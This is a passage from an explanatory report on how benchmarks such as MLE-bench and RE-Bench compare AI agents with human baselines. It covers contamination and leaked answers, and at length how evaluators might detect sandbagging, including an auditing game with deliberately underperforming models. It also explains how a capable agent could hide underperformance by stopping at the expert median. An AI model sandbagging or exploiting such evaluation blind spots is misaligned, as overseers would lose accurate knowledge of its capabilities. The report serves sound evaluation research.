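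This kind of luck had less effect on the original rankings because all the teams faced the same samples. A hard sample lowered everyone's score but left their order largely intact. The agent faces different samples from the teams, so a hard one lowers its rank as well as its score.

Less extreme cases have the same problem. The new test set for the plant disease competition has about 182 images, compared with 1,821 in the original. If each image were marked right or wrong, the difference between the two test scores of a method with 97.4% accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.012, more than twice the gap between gold and bronze. The competition uses a different measure, so this is only a rough guide.

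Rerunning the agent doesn't solve this. Chan and colleagues ran most agents three times and GPT-4o with AIDE 36 times, but always on the same test sets. Their margins of error therefore include the variation between runs but not the variation from which samples OpenAI chose. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* likewise calculates its error ranges by keeping the tasks fixed and resampling the runs.

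Over all 75 competitions, the effects of easy and hard test sets should partly cancel out, so Chan and colleagues expect agents' scores to be comparable with human ones "especially on average". The loss of training data won't cancel out, because it puts agents at a disadvantage in almost every competition with a new test set.

### What OpenAI's check can and cannot detect

Chan and colleagues checked that each competition's sample submission scored similarly on the old and new tests. They also report that sample and gold submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. These checks would catch a serious mistake in the grading code or a very different mix of correct answers in the new test set.

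Sample submission scores reveal little about difficulty. A sample submission often contains placeholders, such as a prediction of 0 for every item in a competition about the magnetic interactions between atoms. Its score depends on the correct answers, not on how hard they are to work out. If OpenAI blurred every image in a test set, a file of placeholders would score the same, while most serious entries would do worse. Placeholders also require no training, so they can't show the effect of having less training data.

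The value of the gold submissions depends on what they were. A file of correct answers would get a perfect score on any test set, however hard. A winning team's program, retrained on the smaller training set, would be much more informative, although it wouldn't show how an average entry would score.

Garikaparthi and colleagues ran a stronger check for ResearchGym, where agents try to improve on a published method that they can't see. The researchers put the hidden method back into the task and confirmed that it achieved roughly its published score. OpenAI could do something similar with the programs that contestants shared on Kaggle, since it already compares agents' code with up to 50 of these programs per competition to detect copying. Running top-, middle- and bottom-ranked programs on the new data would show how far human scores shift.

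### Leaked answers and missing data

An April 2026 copy of the benchmark's page lists known problems in 11 competitions. Four of them reveal test answers to the agent:

- In the kidney task, the test images come with files that outline the structures the agent is supposed to find.
- The smartphone task includes a log from the precise receiver that the organisers used to calculate the correct positions.
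- A gesture recognition task uses a labelled training file as its test data, with the labels still in it.
- In a task about requests for free pizza, a field with the giver's username reveals the outcome.

The competition about atoms has the opposite problem. Kaggle gave contestants the three-dimensional structure of every test molecule, but OpenAI's script leaves these structures out. An agent's low score there may have nothing to do with its ability or effort.

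The leaks also make medal rates less reliable for comparing agents. Four competitions account for 5.3 percentage points of the overall medal rate, so an agent that ignores leaked answers could score up to five points below an equally capable one that uses them.

Chan and colleagues have postponed the repairs until a second version of MLE-bench to avoid invalidating results on the current leaderboard. Until then, developers must include the faulty competitions in their overall scores. For results submitted since late April 2025, the leaderboard marks agents that used leaked answers, but only if their developers notice and report it.

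*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* repaired the kidney, smartphone, gesture and molecule tasks for its own tests. In October 2026, it reported that OpenAI's scripts still contained all four errors. Its repairs change only the files that agents receive, so the kidney task still has three test samples and the smartphone task still has five dates.

### Old contests and new tools

OpenAI copied the contest rankings in 2024, but the date of each contest matters more because OpenAI chose finished competitions whose rankings were unlikely to change. The ranking for a bird-sound task reflects what people achieved in 2013, and the ranking for the Vesuvius task reflects what they achieved in 2023.

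Agents can use methods that didn't exist when the older contests were held, and they can adapt pretrained models to the task. An agent that would have won a bronze medal in 2013 might finish far lower against today's contestants on the same problem.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that technical progress may have made the older competitions easier and that the complexity labels may need updating. Updating the labels would not change the medal thresholds, which would still depend on the original contestants' scores.

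In the 2024 tests, models won medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled to win any in later ones, which Chan and colleagues describe as often more challenging. There are few later competitions to judge by. *AutoMind* (2025) notes that most MLE-bench tasks date from before 2023 and several from 2018 or earlier.

At least three explanations fit this pattern:

| Explanation | Why agents would win more medals in older contests | Evidence that would support it |
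|---|---|---|
| Better tools | Agents have methods that the contestants lacked | People with today's tools also beat the old thresholds easily |
| Difficulty | The older problems are simpler | The pattern disappears among equally difficult contests |
| Exposure | Solutions have been online for longer, so models are more likely to have trained on them | Success drops at each model's training cut-off date |

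The 2024 results can't separate these explanations, because tools, difficulty and exposure all vary with contest date. OpenAI's complexity labels help little, since they already account for today's tools. If a newer model starts winning medals in contests from 2023, it may be more capable or may have trained on those contests' solutions.

### Contamination tests on GPT-4o

Contamination raises a model's score because the model has already seen the test or its solutions, and this advantage doesn't carry over to new problems. Chan and colleagues checked GPT-4o for contamination in two main ways.

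First, they measured how familiar the model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which were typically written by winners explaining their methods. They defined familiarity with a text of T tokens as

familiarity = (1/T) × Σ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Chan and colleagues measured GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition as the average probability the model gives to each token of the competition's text after seeing all the tokens before it. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on. Chan and colleagues found no correlation between GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition and its score there.

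This result is reassuring but not conclusive. A model can learn a winning strategy without remembering the wording of a post, and some posts are easier to predict because they use common phrases. If the most discussed competitions are also the hardest, their difficulty could hide the effect of familiarity, which might help the model on them without giving it above-average scores.

For the second test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand to make them harder to recognise. They removed the competition names, all references to Kaggle, and any text the agent didn't need. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

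The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% range for the difference is about −2.2 to +2.4 points, so recognising the competitions could still account for more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals.

A model that knew the competition well could probably still recognise it from the rewritten description of the molecule task, which keeps the original file names and the term "scalar_coupling_constant". The agent needs these to use the data.

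OpenAI also used software to compare medal-winning programs with public ones and found no plagiarism. The software ignores changes to variable names, so it can catch lightly edited copies. As Chan and colleagues say, reuse of a general strategy is much harder to detect.

### Why the GPT-4o tests do not cover later models

Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about future models. Later models could have trained on newer discussions of the competitions and on MLE-bench's paper and code, which have been public since October 2024. Some developers now train models specifically for machine-learning engineering.

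Medal rates have also risen sharply since GPT-4o, which won medals in less than a tenth of its attempts. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent with a medal rate of 80.0%. Finding little contamination behind GPT-4o's result doesn't show how much there is behind this agent's.

The new test sets may even have increased the risk, because their answers come from training data that contestants could download, whereas Kaggle often never released the answers to the original tests. Chan and colleagues warn that models may have trained on these datasets. In an early experiment, a version of GPT-4 was given the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset and reproduced several more.

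*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined recent base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for these examples substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. These findings make the clean result for GPT-4o a poor guide to newer models, though they don't show how much contamination affects MLE-bench.

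Detection software can't yet reliably establish whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several detectors on OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on one part of a mathematics benchmark and kept another part for testing. No method could reliably tell the two parts apart. One problem was that parts of a benchmark can differ in style or difficulty, and a detector may mistake these differences for signs of training.

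*MLE-STAR* (2025) compared solutions from an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 25 discussions from seven competitions. A second Google model judged all of the solutions to be sufficiently new. The check covered less than a tenth of the competitions in MLE-bench, and a program can be new as a whole but still use a trick from a winner's post.

*AgentGA* (2026), which used another set of public Kaggle competitions, interprets its human comparison more cautiously. It treats the share of people its agent beats as a measure of performance with whatever public knowledge the model has, not of solving each problem from scratch. Comparing two agents that use the same model partly controls for this knowledge, although one agent may make better use of it.

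Models are less likely to have seen newer tasks in training, and the human scores for those tasks are more recent. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) uses recent research competitions, and its makers plan to add newer competitions and retire those that models have mastered. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 that probably appeared after the training cut-off dates of widely used models. This protection is temporary, because later models can train on those papers.

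### RE-Bench experts and their AI tools

RE-Bench avoids the problem of new test sets because METR's experts and the agents attempted the same tasks with the same scoring. However, the experts' average score of 0.64 includes any help they got from the internet and the AI tools available by late 2024. If AI tools added 0.1 to the average, an agent that scored 0.6 would be below METR's baseline but above the same experts without AI tools. METR would find it difficult to estimate this effect now without recordings of the sessions.

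Repeating the human attempts with current tools would update the baseline, but it would then mainly measure how much people can add to an agent's work. Since RE-Bench shows people their scores as they work, an expert could run a strong agent, try to improve on its solution, and keep whichever version scored higher. Experts with access to the best agent would then rarely score lower than the agent alone, and the human baseline would rise with every new model.

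A baseline set without AI tools would age more slowly and give a clearer comparison between people and agents. METR would have to enforce the ban on AI tools and recruit new experts, since the original ones already know the tasks.

To measure how much the tools help, METR could ask one group to work with them and another to work without them. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, METR would need about 63 attempts per group, or nine per task, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. At the earlier estimate of $1,850 per attempt, the labour for both groups would cost about $233,000.

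## What a score below the human baseline shows

A score below the human baseline suggests sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, only if the agent would rarely score that low at full effort. The experts' results don't show how often it would, so an evaluator who relies on them may accuse an agent that is doing its best or clear one that is sandbagging. Comparing an agent's score with its other scores is more informative, but evaluators who did this in a careful 2025 test still misjudged most of the models.

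### The probability that matters

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a low score should change an evaluator's mind. Let S mean that the agent is sandbagging, H that it is honest (making a full effort) and L that it gets a low score. Then

P(S | L) = P(L | S) P(S) / [P(L | S) P(S) + P(L | H) P(H)]

Suppose that before the test the evaluator puts the chance of sandbagging at 5%, and that a sandbagging agent would score low 90% of the time. If an honest agent of this kind scores low 60% of the time, a low score raises the chance of sandbagging only slightly, to about 7%:

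(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.073

Now suppose that only 18% of experts score that low. An evaluator who replaces the 60% with 18% gets 21%, almost three times the correct answer. The 18% would be the right figure if the agent were an expert drawn at random from the baseline.

The same mistake can hide sandbagging on tasks that suit agents better than people. Writing fast GPU code may be one such task, since o1-preview outscored every expert at it on RE-Bench. If 60% of experts score low on such a task but an honest agent does so only 2% of the time, a low score from an agent should raise the estimated chance that it is sandbagging to 70%.

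| Type of task | Experts who score low | Honest agents that score low | Chance of sandbagging, using the experts' figure | Chance of sandbagging, using the agents' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier for experts | 18% | 60% | 21% | 7% |
| Easier for agents | 60% | 2% | 7% | 70% |

Even if the figure for honest agents is right, a low score may be anomalous without being deliberate. Suppose that in 1,000 hypothetical test runs, the agent is honest and everything works in 750, a tool or scaffold is faulty in 200, and the agent is sandbagging in 50. If runs in the first group score low 10% of the time and runs in the other two score low 90% of the time, there will be 300 low scores. Of these, 75 reflect the agent's limits, 180 a fault and 45 sandbagging. Three quarters of the low scores are therefore anomalous, but only 15% come from sandbagging.

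### Human difficulty and agent difficulty

The experts' results would be a reasonable substitute for the agent's if people and agents found the same tasks hard. To some extent they do. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated how hard tasks are for AI models purely from which models succeeded at them, then compared the estimates with human working times. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of success is

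P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On METR's 170 tasks, which include RE-Bench, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human working time, which accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human working time.

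METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, which makes a strong relationship easier to find. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the R² between predicted and actual human times was only 0.45. METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours, so human time can't distinguish between them, yet Claude Opus 4.5's success rates on the five RE-Bench tasks in METR's current collection ranged from 0% to 100%.

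Tasks that people find easy can be especially misleading. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, sorted its tasks by how long a skilled person would need:

| Human time | Share of tasks that are hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

The order is as expected, but almost half of the tasks that people find easy are hard for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the demands of reading and interacting with a screen. An evaluator who treated failures on short tasks as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

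The strongest models also fail some short software tasks. In March 2026, METR recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply on long ones. METR describes such failures as something language models occasionally do, though they can look very strange beside a 12-hour time horizon.

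METR's time-horizon model measures a task's difficulty only by how long it takes humans. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models" and names it as one of the two largest sources of uncertainty, along with the choice of tasks. METR considers it reasonable to give each task a separate difficulty for models, but says this would have required changes too large for that analysis. It guesses that with this change the time horizons would stay within their present error ranges, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. That is somewhat reassuring for an average over about 230 tasks, but much less helpful for interpreting one agent's failure on one task.

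### Human success rates at each task length

One objection to METR's method is that it should compare models with people's actual success rates rather than a fixed 50%. An evaluator could do this by checking, for each task length, whether the model succeeds more often than METR's recruits did. According to METR's fitted curves, OpenAI's GPT-5 was more reliable than the recruits on tasks of up to about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

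This comparison gives an absurd result for Claude Opus 4.5. Its curve is nearly parallel to the human one, so the two don't cross until tasks reach 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. A small change in the human curve moves the crossing point far. On METR's curve, its recruits have a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would have managed 50%, Opus 4.5 would fall behind them on any task longer than about 36 minutes.

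The true human success curve is uncertain because METR's payment scheme encouraged people to give up. On a two-hour task, Opus 4.5 is above human level under one assumption about the recruits and below it under the other. Its own chance of success is the same under both assumptions, and an evaluator needs that chance to judge its effort.

### Ordinary causes of low scores

The same model can have very different chances of success with different software around it. GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench was about ten times as high with AIDE as with MLAB, and the results of Chan and colleagues also show where the attempts went wrong:

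| Outcome of GPT-4o's attempts | AIDE | OpenHands | MLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No submission | 29.3% | 40.9% | 34.4% |
| Invalid submission | 15.8% | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Valid, but not above the median | 40.5% | 44.9% | 42.4% |
| Above the median, no medal | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Medal | 8.7% | 4.4% | 0.8% |

A missing or invalid file says little about the quality of the model's machine learning, and nothing at all about its intentions.

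How surprising a result is also depends on the scaffold, even when the Kaggle rankings used for comparison are the same. If results in different competitions are independent, an honest GPT-4o would win no medals in the 75 competitions at most 0.1% of the time with AIDE, but up to 55% of the time with MLAB. A run with no medals would therefore need an explanation with AIDE but would be quite ordinary with MLAB.

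Chan and colleagues found mundane problems in the agents' logs. MLAB often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Agents ran commands that used up the computer's memory or disk space, so the system shut down their programs and their runs ended early. They rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run. Any of these problems could look like a lack of effort to someone who saw only the score, as could ending a run within minutes or skipping the file check.

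Chan and colleagues fixed many of the most obvious faults in all three scaffolds before recording these results, but expected others to remain. They could not test Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google's system kept blocking the model's output as recitation of existing text. Counting the blocked attempts as failures might have given a capable model a score near zero.

An agent can score below the human baseline because the benchmark is flawed. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent psychometrics* that graders sometimes check for things that aren't in the instructions. They cite work in which such problems made estimates of agents' performance wrong by up to 100%. Too short a time limit can also produce a low score.

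METR tries to remove these causes before it reports a result. According to METR, its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set. They check that the agent had enough tokens, and they often have to restart runs because the software or a task has broken. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

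Checking for ordinary faults makes a low score more informative. In the earlier example, faults affected 200 of 1,000 runs, and sandbagging accounted for 15% of the low scores. If better checks reduced the faulty runs to 20 and the other 180 worked normally, sandbagging would account for 29%. Checking for faults first is therefore part of looking for sandbagging, and it requires no human scores.

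### Repeated attempts

The simplest comparison is between an agent's own attempts at the same task. One good result among several poor ones shows that the agent can do the task, unless it was a lucky guess. The poor results must then have a cause other than inability, such as chance, a fault or a lack of effort.

A series of poor results is harder to interpret. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it fails half its attempts on the mixed tasks, it fails half its attempts overall. The chance of six failures in a row on a randomly chosen task is then about 34%, because GPT-5 always fails on a third of the tasks. If every attempt were independent, the chance would be 1 in 64.

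Suppose again that the chance of sandbagging is 5% before the test, and that a sandbagging agent would always fail. One failure raises the chance to about 10%, and six raise it to only about 13%. An evaluator who wrongly treated the six attempts as independent would get 77%.

Repeated attempts show how much luck affects the agent's results, which an evaluator needs to know before interpreting any single score. They won't reveal a cause that affects every attempt in the same way, such as a broken tool that makes the agent fail each time.

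### Earlier models in the same family

A new model should usually do at least as well as the one it replaces. METR gives the success rates of two successive Anthropic models on four RE-Bench tasks:

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | 0% | 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling Law Experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Fix Embedding | 50% | 100% |

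An evaluator who expected Opus 4.6 to match Opus 4.5 would have predicted scores that were far too low on all four tasks. If Opus 4.6 had scored only 25% on the Rust task despite being capable of its actual score, an evaluator comparing it with Opus 4.5 would not have noticed the underperformance.

The earlier model's score is more useful as a minimum. If Opus 4.6 had never succeeded at Fix Embedding, which Opus 4.5 completed half the time, METR would have had good reason to check the set-up and rerun the test. How much weight to give such a drop depends on how often an honest new model does worse than its predecessor on a particular task. METR's figures don't show this, because they cover only public tasks on which Opus 4.5 sometimes failed. They leave out the tasks it always completed, on which a new model could only match it or do worse.

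A scaffold tuned to an older model may also work poorly with a newer one, and the developer may have improved one skill at the expense of another. If both models were sandbagging on a task, comparing their scores would not reveal it.

### Predicting a score from other results

A more systematic approach is to predict how an agent should do on a task from its results elsewhere. Ge and colleagues did this for four coding benchmarks by estimating the abilities of models and scaffolds separately:

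P = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

If a model has an ability of 1.5 and a task has a difficulty of 1, the predicted chance of success with a good scaffold, worth 0.5, is σ(1), or 73%. With a poor scaffold, worth −1, it is σ(−0.5), or 38%. Such a prediction is much closer to what an evaluator needs than a human baseline is, because it describes a particular model using particular software on a particular task.

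Ge and colleagues tested the predictions on results they had held back. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. The simple alternatives in the last column use average success rates.

| What the method had not seen | AUC | AUC of a simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
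| A pairing of a familiar model with a familiar scaffold | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Some of the tasks in a familiar benchmark | 0.76–0.84 | 0.66–0.73 |
| An entire benchmark | 0.70–0.74 | 0.57–0.64 |

The AUC in the first row is impressive, but it measures how well the predictions rank successes above failures, not the error rate for detecting sandbagging. None of the tests included models known to be sandbagging. A model's performance could also differ considerably from the prediction without any sandbagging. For an untested pairing on the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark, the average error in estimated ability was 0.79. With an error of that size, a task with a predicted 50% chance of success could have a true chance of 31% or 69%.

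The method can't make predictions for a model or scaffold missing from its data, so someone has to test a newly released model before the method can provide an expected score. On SWE-bench Verified, running an agent on about ten randomly chosen tasks gave as accurate an estimate of its ability as the method did without running any. The method would also need some work before it could be applied to research benchmarks. It handles only success or failure, whereas RE-Bench gives continuous scores. According to Ge and colleagues, MLE-bench has no public record of each agent's result on each task, and Liu and colleagues ran models on 38 of its competitions themselves.

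In those tests, MLE-bench tasks had lower discrimination than METR's tasks, meaning that success was less closely tied to a model's ability. A failure on MLE-bench is therefore weaker evidence of sandbagging. If an agent's ability is one unit above a task's difficulty, then without sandbagging it fails 12% of the time when discrimination (a) is 2 and 38% of the time when a is 0.5. With the same assumptions as before (a 5% prior and a 90% chance of failure when sandbagging), a failure raises the chance of sandbagging to 28% when a is 2 but only 11% when a is 0.5.

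All such predictions assume that the agent tried its best on the tasks used to estimate its ability. They work best for detecting when an agent does well on most tasks but much worse than predicted on a few similar ones.

### A blind test of sandbagging detection

An evaluator can also try harder to bring out an agent's ability and see whether the score rises. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well this and other methods identify sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they were able to. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer.

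A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It read the models' answers, tried different instructions and examined the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
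| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The team classified one model correctly at first and two after training. Initially, it flagged all three honest models and described Cedar as the only one fit for release. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the game rewarded high probabilities. The team had done better in an easier practice game, where it flagged none of the three honest models.

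The most instructive mistake involved Yew, a copy of a small model that the team knew to be honest. Extra layers made Yew look larger without changing its behaviour, so the team expected more from it and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An evaluator who expects an agent to perform like an expert, without evidence that it can, could make the same mistake.

Ten models across the two games are far too few to measure an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues say. A useful test would need a low rate of false alarms. Suppose that 5% of models sandbag and a test catches 90% of them. A flagged model is then at least as likely to be sandbagging as not only if the test wrongly flags no more than 4.7% of honest models. An evaluator would need to test 59 honest models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 5%, but the final game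 included only three honest models.

### Better prompts and fine-tuning

Changing the instructions was a poor way to tell the models apart. The team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses that should not have helped an honest model. Some honest models improved at least as much as Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts. With so many combinations, some scores were bound to rise by chance, and the team did not have time to repeat each test enough to rule this out.

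Fine-tuning worked much better. The team repeatedly trained each model on one correct solution from a stronger model, which restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's weak test, but Taylor and colleagues later did, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

However, honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small model that the team knew to be honest gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. The game's rules counted a model as sandbagging if it scored at least 10 points below its ability, so a 10-point gain could come from either an honest model or a sandbagging one. A gain can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Oak rose 35 points but had been hiding only about 13, and the rest of the gain came from the training.

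Adding random noise to a model's internal values can also disrupt sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game and compared each model's best score under noise with its normal score. On average, the best score was 9% higher on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 4% higher where it was not. The two sets of gains overlapped heavily. If both follow a bell curve, a sandbagging case would show a larger gain than a non-sandbagging case only about two thirds of the time.

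Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A model's score could rise because the model stopped deliberately underperforming or because elicitation improved. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do may not need to know which happened, but one who wants to know whether it was being deceptive does, and the higher score doesn't show this.

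### Later work on elicitation

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning on correct answers the most widely used elicitation method. Its own method changes selected parts of a model, and it reports recovering hidden ability with minimal effect on the accuracy of honest models. A rising score counts as evidence of sandbagging only if honest models are checked in this way. The study set aside 400 multiple-choice questions for training and adjustment, while RE-Bench has seven tasks.

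*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports similar success without any training. Its method adjusts a model's internal activity while the model runs, and it recovered as much ability as fine-tuning did from 11 models trained to do badly unless given a password. The internal signal the method uses also detected sandbagging on new sets of questions, but not sandbagging produced in a different way. An evaluator wouldn't know how a real model's sandbagging had arisen, so success on these 11 models may not carry over to real ones.

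Most of this work tries to recover hidden ability, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) says that methods for detecting the underperformance itself are underdeveloped. Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models 11 questions about sandbagging. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave false confessions on three of them, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on six.

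Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear correct answers and no open-ended research tasks. In their tests with noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in its one fine-tuning example, and most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Fine-tuning on a correct solution would be hard to interpret on RE-Bench or MLE-bench for the same reason. Training an agent on RE-Bench's reference solution, or on a winning Kaggle program, could teach it the answer and so raise even an honest agent's score.

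Training on a different task would avoid giving away the answer. It worked for Cedar, which sandbagged on most tests, but had no effect on Oak, which sandbagged on one. It also raised an honest model's score by 10 points. When good examples are unavailable, Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This is possible in principle on RE-Bench and MLE-bench because they score results automatically, but each attempt can take hours, and an honest agent would probably improve too.

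### Where human scores still help

Human results are good evidence that a task is possible. If people have completed it with the same files and under the same rules as an agent, an evaluator can rule out an impossible task as the reason for the agent's failure. This is true of RE-Bench, where METR's experts worked in the same environment as the agents. The evidence is weaker for MLE-bench because the contestants succeeded on the original competitions, and OpenAI changed the data in most of them. The share of experts who scored zero also shows how easily a competent person can fail.

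A human success is most useful as evidence when models have all failed a task, because results from models alone can't distinguish a very hard task from a broken one. Liu and colleagues excluded tasks that no model had completed from their Cybench analysis because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. A single human success shows that a task can be done, but not that any current agent should be able to do it.

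Human times can also be used to rank tasks roughly by difficulty before any agent has attempted them. When Liu and colleagues predicted human times for Cybench from models' results, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the actual time. A test designer could do the reverse and use human times to predict an agent's results, choosing tasks of various lengths so that the agent is likely to succeed at some and fail at others. If it fails at all of them, the results don't show which tasks it should have been able to do.

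The order is most informative among closely related tasks. Some of METR's task families contain easier and harder versions of the same problem. If an agent repeatedly completed a version that takes people four hours but failed one that takes them 20 minutes, the shorter task might have a fault or require something agents find difficult, such as reading a screen. An evaluator would then read the logs and rerun the shorter task with another scaffold.

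## Agents that score above the human baseline

An agent that could outperform the experts can hold back and still look expert-level. Suppose the median expert scores 0.9 on a RE-Bench task, and an agent that could score 1.5 deliberately stops at 1.0. The agent has given up a third of its possible score, but an evaluator who compares it with the experts sees a result slightly above the median and has no reason to investigate.

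If C is the highest score the agent could reach, R the score it actually gets and H the human comparison point, then

true shortfall = C − R

visible shortfall = H − R, or 0 if R is at least H

In this example, the agent scores 0.5 below its ceiling, but the comparison with experts shows no shortfall. The agent could hide a shortfall of C − H, or 0.6, by stopping exactly at the experts' median. A stronger agent with a ceiling of 3 could hide 2.1. An agent with a ceiling of 0.6 would score below the experts even at full effort, so the comparison can make a weak agent look as if it is holding back and miss a strong agent that is.

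A stricter comparison point doesn't solve the problem. If the best expert scored 1.8, the agent would fall short both when it scored 1.0 and when it did its best and scored 1.5.

Pass marks and medals leave out even more, because they don't record how far above the threshold an agent scored. When METR estimates time horizons, it counts a RE-Bench attempt as a success if it at least matches the average expert, so scores of 1.0 and 1.5 could both count as successes. In an MLE-bench competition with 1,221 teams, an agent capable of first place could finish 12th and still win gold.

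### Where agents stand now

In late 2024, experts still scored slightly higher on RE-Bench than the best agents when both had eight hours. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the average expert in at least 86% of its attempts on four of the tasks.

Models have caught up with other human baselines about as quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that models have repeatedly gone from well below an expert baseline to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. In late 2023, experts with PhDs scored 65% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, leading models had passed the experts.

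Medal rates on the 22 low-complexity MLE-bench competitions have more than doubled since 2024. The table combines entries from the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain with two results from Li and colleagues, whose agent is called Praxist. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

| Agent and model | Year | Medal rate | Time limit | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview | 2024 | 35.9% | 24 hours | Average of repeated runs |
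| R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 2025 | 68.2% | 12 hours | Average of repeated runs |
| MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 80.3% | 12 hours | Average of repeated runs |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 81.8% | 24 or 36 hours | One run through the benchmark |
| Praxist with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 90.9% | 24 or 36 hours | Best accepted attempt in each competition |
| Disarray with four models | 2026 | 90.9% | 24 hours | Average of repeated runs, with some use of leaked answers |

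MLEvolve's 80.3% is the best 2026 figure that is reasonably comparable with the earlier two. A random entrant would win medals in at most about 24% of these competitions, so agents now far exceed that level.

Newer models account for only part of the rise from 35.9% to 68.2%. In May 2025, o1-preview reached 48.2% with R&D-Agent, the scaffold used for the GPT-5 result. About 12 points of the rise therefore came from a better scaffold and 20 from switching to GPT-5, which was given half as much time. This split is approximate, since R&D-Agent may have improved between the two tests.

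Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, made a cleaner comparison by running Gemini 3 Pro with three scaffolds on the same hardware for 24 hours. The model won medals in 53.0% of the easier competitions with AIDE, 56.1% with a scaffold called AIRA-dojo and 74.2% with MARS. An evaluator who saw only the AIDE result, which is well above a random entrant's, might not have suspected that changing only the scaffold could raise the score by 21 points.

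The 22 competitions are also close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate strong agents from stronger ones. Praxist won 20 medals in them, 19 of them gold, so its medal count has almost no room to improve. Many of the remaining failures come from a few competitions. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) calculated in *EurekAgent* how often earlier agents on the leaderboard had won medals in each of seven competitions. The rate was 57.0% for detecting cancer in tissue images but only 0.4% each for identifying dog breeds and for one of the tabular data problems. In that tabular competition, the top and median human scores are almost the same, so missing a medal is little evidence of a poor model.

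### Why the 2026 results can't be ranked

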